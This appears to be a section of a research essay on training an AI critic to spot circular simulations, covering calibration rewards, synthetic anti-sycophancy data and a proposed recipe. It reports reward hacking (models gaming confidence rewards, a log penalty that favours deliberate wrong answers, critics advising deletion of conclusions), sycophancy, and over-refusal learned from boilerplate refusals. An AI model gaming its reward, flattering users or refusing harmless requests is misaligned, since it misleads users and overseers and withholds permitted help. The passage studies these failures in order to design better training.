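A program could check the answers to all of these tasks. Xi and colleagues also tried news summaries, which a program can't check in this way, and used another model's quality score as the correct answer. The critic's average error in predicting that score fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. That shows the critic learned how the other model scores summaries, but those scores may or may not reflect quality.

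### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A verdict of "circular" earns the same in stage one whether the critic is sure or guessing. To reward calibrated confidence as well, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the model's reported confidence q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. At p = 0.7, a model earns 0.49 on average if it reports 0.7 and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

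Not every such rule works. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence, so the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with this reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six unfamiliar tests it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises this kind of reward and reports that models can game the confidence part in practice.

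Calibration also depends on the share of training simulations that are flawed. If a critic is well calibrated on a set in which half are flawed, its 90% confidence that a simulation has a flaw will be too high on a set in which only a fifth are flawed. A developer should publish the share so that users can adjust the critic's confidence for their own simulations.

### Synthetic data against sycophancy

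The critic should also give the same verdict whoever is asking. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train this. It turned labelled examples, such as a film review marked as positive, into true or false claims. An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, so the professor's opinion gave no clue to the right answer.

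After brief training on this data, Google's Flan-PaLM models were 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions without a correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every wrong sum.

Wei and colleagues removed the claims that each model couldn't judge without the professor's opinion. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, training on that claim teaches it to agree or disagree at random. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without this filter. A model that critiques simulations would need the same precaution, because training it to report faults it can't detect would teach it to guess.

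Later work shows that a model trained on one-sided examples can reject true premises as well as false ones. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and answers that rejected it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that the model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding true examples in the same format reduced the problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired every wrong user opinion with a right one, so that the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing.

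Even balanced data may not teach a model to resist unsupported objections while still accepting good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking test, one Llama model then gave way 33 points less often, but was also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown a good source. Training on both skills together helped, but failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test.

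### A proposed recipe

The following recipe combines these lessons for simulations. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. Write a program that generates imaginary towns. In some of them a programme works, and in others it does nothing. The critic never sees which.
2. For each town, generate a pair of papers with the same topic, length and headline number. In the flawed paper, the author wrote the effect into the code. In the sound one, the effect follows from rules and measurements with independent support.
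3. Label each paper by running its whole analysis in both kinds of town. If the headline effect is the same whether or not the programme works, the paper is circular.
4. Present each paper with different users. An excited, a neutral and an anxious user each submit both papers, once as Python practice and once as advice to a council, which makes 12 prompts per pair. The stakes can change how much the critic says, but the verdict should stay the same.
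5. Add a second message to some conversations. Half of these messages contain only insistence, and half contain real evidence that should change the verdict.
6. Score the verdict, the location of the fault, false alarms and manner separately.

The test in step 3 is based on Wendy Parker's question of whether a simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. It covers several kinds of circularity. A model tuned to match a town's records will match them whether or not the hypothesis is true, and an engagement score that counts time spent with staff will rise in either case.

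Labelling by execution has a close precedent in software. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a model that checks coding agents' work, received +1 in training for approving work that passed its tests or rejecting work that failed them, and −1 otherwise. The tests supplied the labels, so most training examples needed no written explanation.

The pairs also need quality checks, and the ones Ebadian and colleagues used when building their flawed experiment designs would work here. They discarded a pair if one experiment could satisfy both versions, if a reader would need the original publication to spot the flaw, or if odd wording revealed the flaw.

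A second stage could follow Critique-RL. Another model would revise each paper using the critique, and the developer would rerun the test. The critic would earn a reward if the flawed paper no longer made its unsupported claim and the sound paper still made its supported one. Without the second condition, the critic could earn the reward by always advising the other model to delete the paper's conclusions.

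### One pair and its scores

Suppose both papers claim that giving volunteers referral cards for their friends increases the number of volunteers by a third. Both use the recruitment model from earlier, in which each original volunteer eventually accounts for 1/(1 − r) people. Only the source of r, the average number of people each volunteer brings in, differs:

```python
# Flawed paper: the author chose the rates
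rate = {"card": 0.40, "no card": 0.20}

# Sound paper: a randomised trial, 400 volunteers per group
rate = trial.groupby("group")["recruits"].mean()
```

With rates of 0.40 and 0.20, the ratio is (1/0.6) / (1/0.8) = 1.33. The generator runs each paper's analysis in a town where the cards work and in one where they don't:

| Paper | Cards work | Cards do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1.33 | 1.33 |
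| Sound | about 1.33 | about 1.00 |

In the first town, the flawed paper's conclusion is true only by luck, so the label has to describe the evidence rather than whether the conclusion is true.

The sound paper isn't perfect, because it assumes that people who join through a friend recruit as many others as the original volunteers do. A critic that mentions this as a limitation is right, and the scoring shouldn't count it as a false alarm. Saying that the author made up the recruitment rates would be a false alarm.

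Each critic gives a probability q that the paper is circular. Its verdict score is 1 − (q − truth)², where truth is 1 for the flawed paper and 0 for the sound one. The four critics in the table and their manner scores are invented.

| Critic | q, flawed | q, sound | Average verdict score | Finds the line in the flawed paper | False alarms on the sound paper | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
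| Flatterer | 5% | 5% | 0.55 | No | 0 | 0.9 |
| Objector | 95% | 95% | 0.55 | Yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| Fence-sitter | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | No | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good critic | 90% | 10% | 0.99 | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |

Testing only on the flawed paper would rank the objector first, and scoring only manner would favour the flatterer. The fence-sitter gets a verdict score of 0.75 without reading anything, so a model that scores lower does worse than one with no opinion.

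Training needs a single number, and one reasonable choice is

reward = verdict + 0.5 × location + 0.2 × manner − 0.5 × false alarms

where manner counts only if the verdict is on the correct side of 50%, so that politeness can't make up for a wrong answer. The bonus for location equals the penalty for a false alarm, so a critic that is exactly 50% sure gains nothing by objecting. Averaged over the two papers, the flatterer gets 0.64, the objector 0.59, the fence-sitter 0.75 and the good critic 1.40. The developer should still report the four parts separately, because one total can hide a rise in false alarms.

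The critic needs a separate score for locating the fault because it can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two responses and explain which is better. Typically, 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed explanation. Adding a reward for raising the same main points as a human critic improved both the models' choices and their explanations. In the proposed recipe, the generator can check location without a human by comparing the line the critic identifies with the line it changed.

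### What prompting can do instead

Changing a model's instructions takes far less work and computation than training it as a critic. In the mechanics study, Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with the answer form that offers "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asks for an explanation. The form doesn't tell models to look for flaws. "Both right" counts pairs in which the model solved the sound problem and rejected the flawed one.

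| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose significantly in three of the four models, and three models solved fewer sound problems. The new form was still a large improvement overall for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. It changed several things at once, so the word "flawed" may not be the only cause of the improvement.

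Opus 5 was evidently able to reject these problems before anyone changed the form. For a model like that, a developer could start with a form that asks whether a simulation's headline result was built in ("yes", "no" or "can't tell") and which line shows it. Training would make more sense for faults that a model misses even when the form asks about them.

Telling a critic not to be sycophantic can have a similar drawback, because the critic may become vague, which doesn't help the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested an instruction against sycophancy on questions where the user held a false belief. The instruction reduced errors that matched the belief by up to 6.5 points in some settings. But with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one in about a fifth of cases.

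### How the training could go wrong

A critic may learn to recognise amateur writing instead of faults. If most flawed papers in the training data contain words like "resonance" and most sound ones read like journal articles, the critic can score well without checking where any number came from. It would then reject an amateur's careful work and approve a professor's circular simulation. The generator should write both flawed and sound papers in each style. It should also include flawed papers that load made-up rates from a data file and sound papers that type a published figure directly into the code, or the critic may learn to treat reading a file as a sign of sound work.

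Stock phrases in the example critiques could also teach a model to find fault based on superficial cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that boilerplate refusals in training data encouraged models to rely on such cues and wrongly refuse harmless requests. Training on only the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals with little loss of safety. Example critiques should probably go straight to the relevant line of code, without a standard opening such as "I have to be honest with you".

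Graders can also make the same mistakes as the critic. The proposed labels for verdict and location come from running code, but a language model would probably have to score the critique's manner and decide whether an objection is a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues tested AI graders on 49 labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly by itself and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with a human's critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. A small set of human critiques could therefore make the grading much more reliable.

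Examples generated by code also leave out some cases. If no generated town opens a community centre in the same month it starts its programme, the critic won't learn to check for one.

The hardest problem is transfer from planted faults to real submissions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) inserted severe flaws into 100 good research proposals, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But models were too lenient on the subtler flaws that occur naturally in weak proposals. High scores on planted faults may therefore be poor predictors of how well a model critiques a theory someone has developed over a month of conversations.

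Training a model to find one kind of fault may not help it find another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained to reject false questions about valid images. On reasonable questions about invalid images, its failure rate rose from 45% to 74%. This result comes from a single training run, but it is a good reason to keep some kinds of fault out of training and use them only for testing.

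In Critique-RL's tests on TheoremQA, which has harder questions from several fields, one actor got only about 22% of its answers right. The trained critic judged those answers correctly 51% of the time. The rival critics managed only 21% to 24%, about what they would get by approving everything. But the trained critic still did worse than if it had called every answer wrong, which would have scored 78%.

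Open-ended theories are even further from the training data. Until someone defines "community coherence", nobody can generate a town in which it is known to have deepened. A developer could train narrower skills, such as recognising whether a prediction names a measure and a date, and could use real experiments with known outcomes, like those in EDB-Bio, to train the critic's confidence. To test whether this training carries over to real submissions, experts would have to grade the critic on submissions it had never seen, including sound ones.
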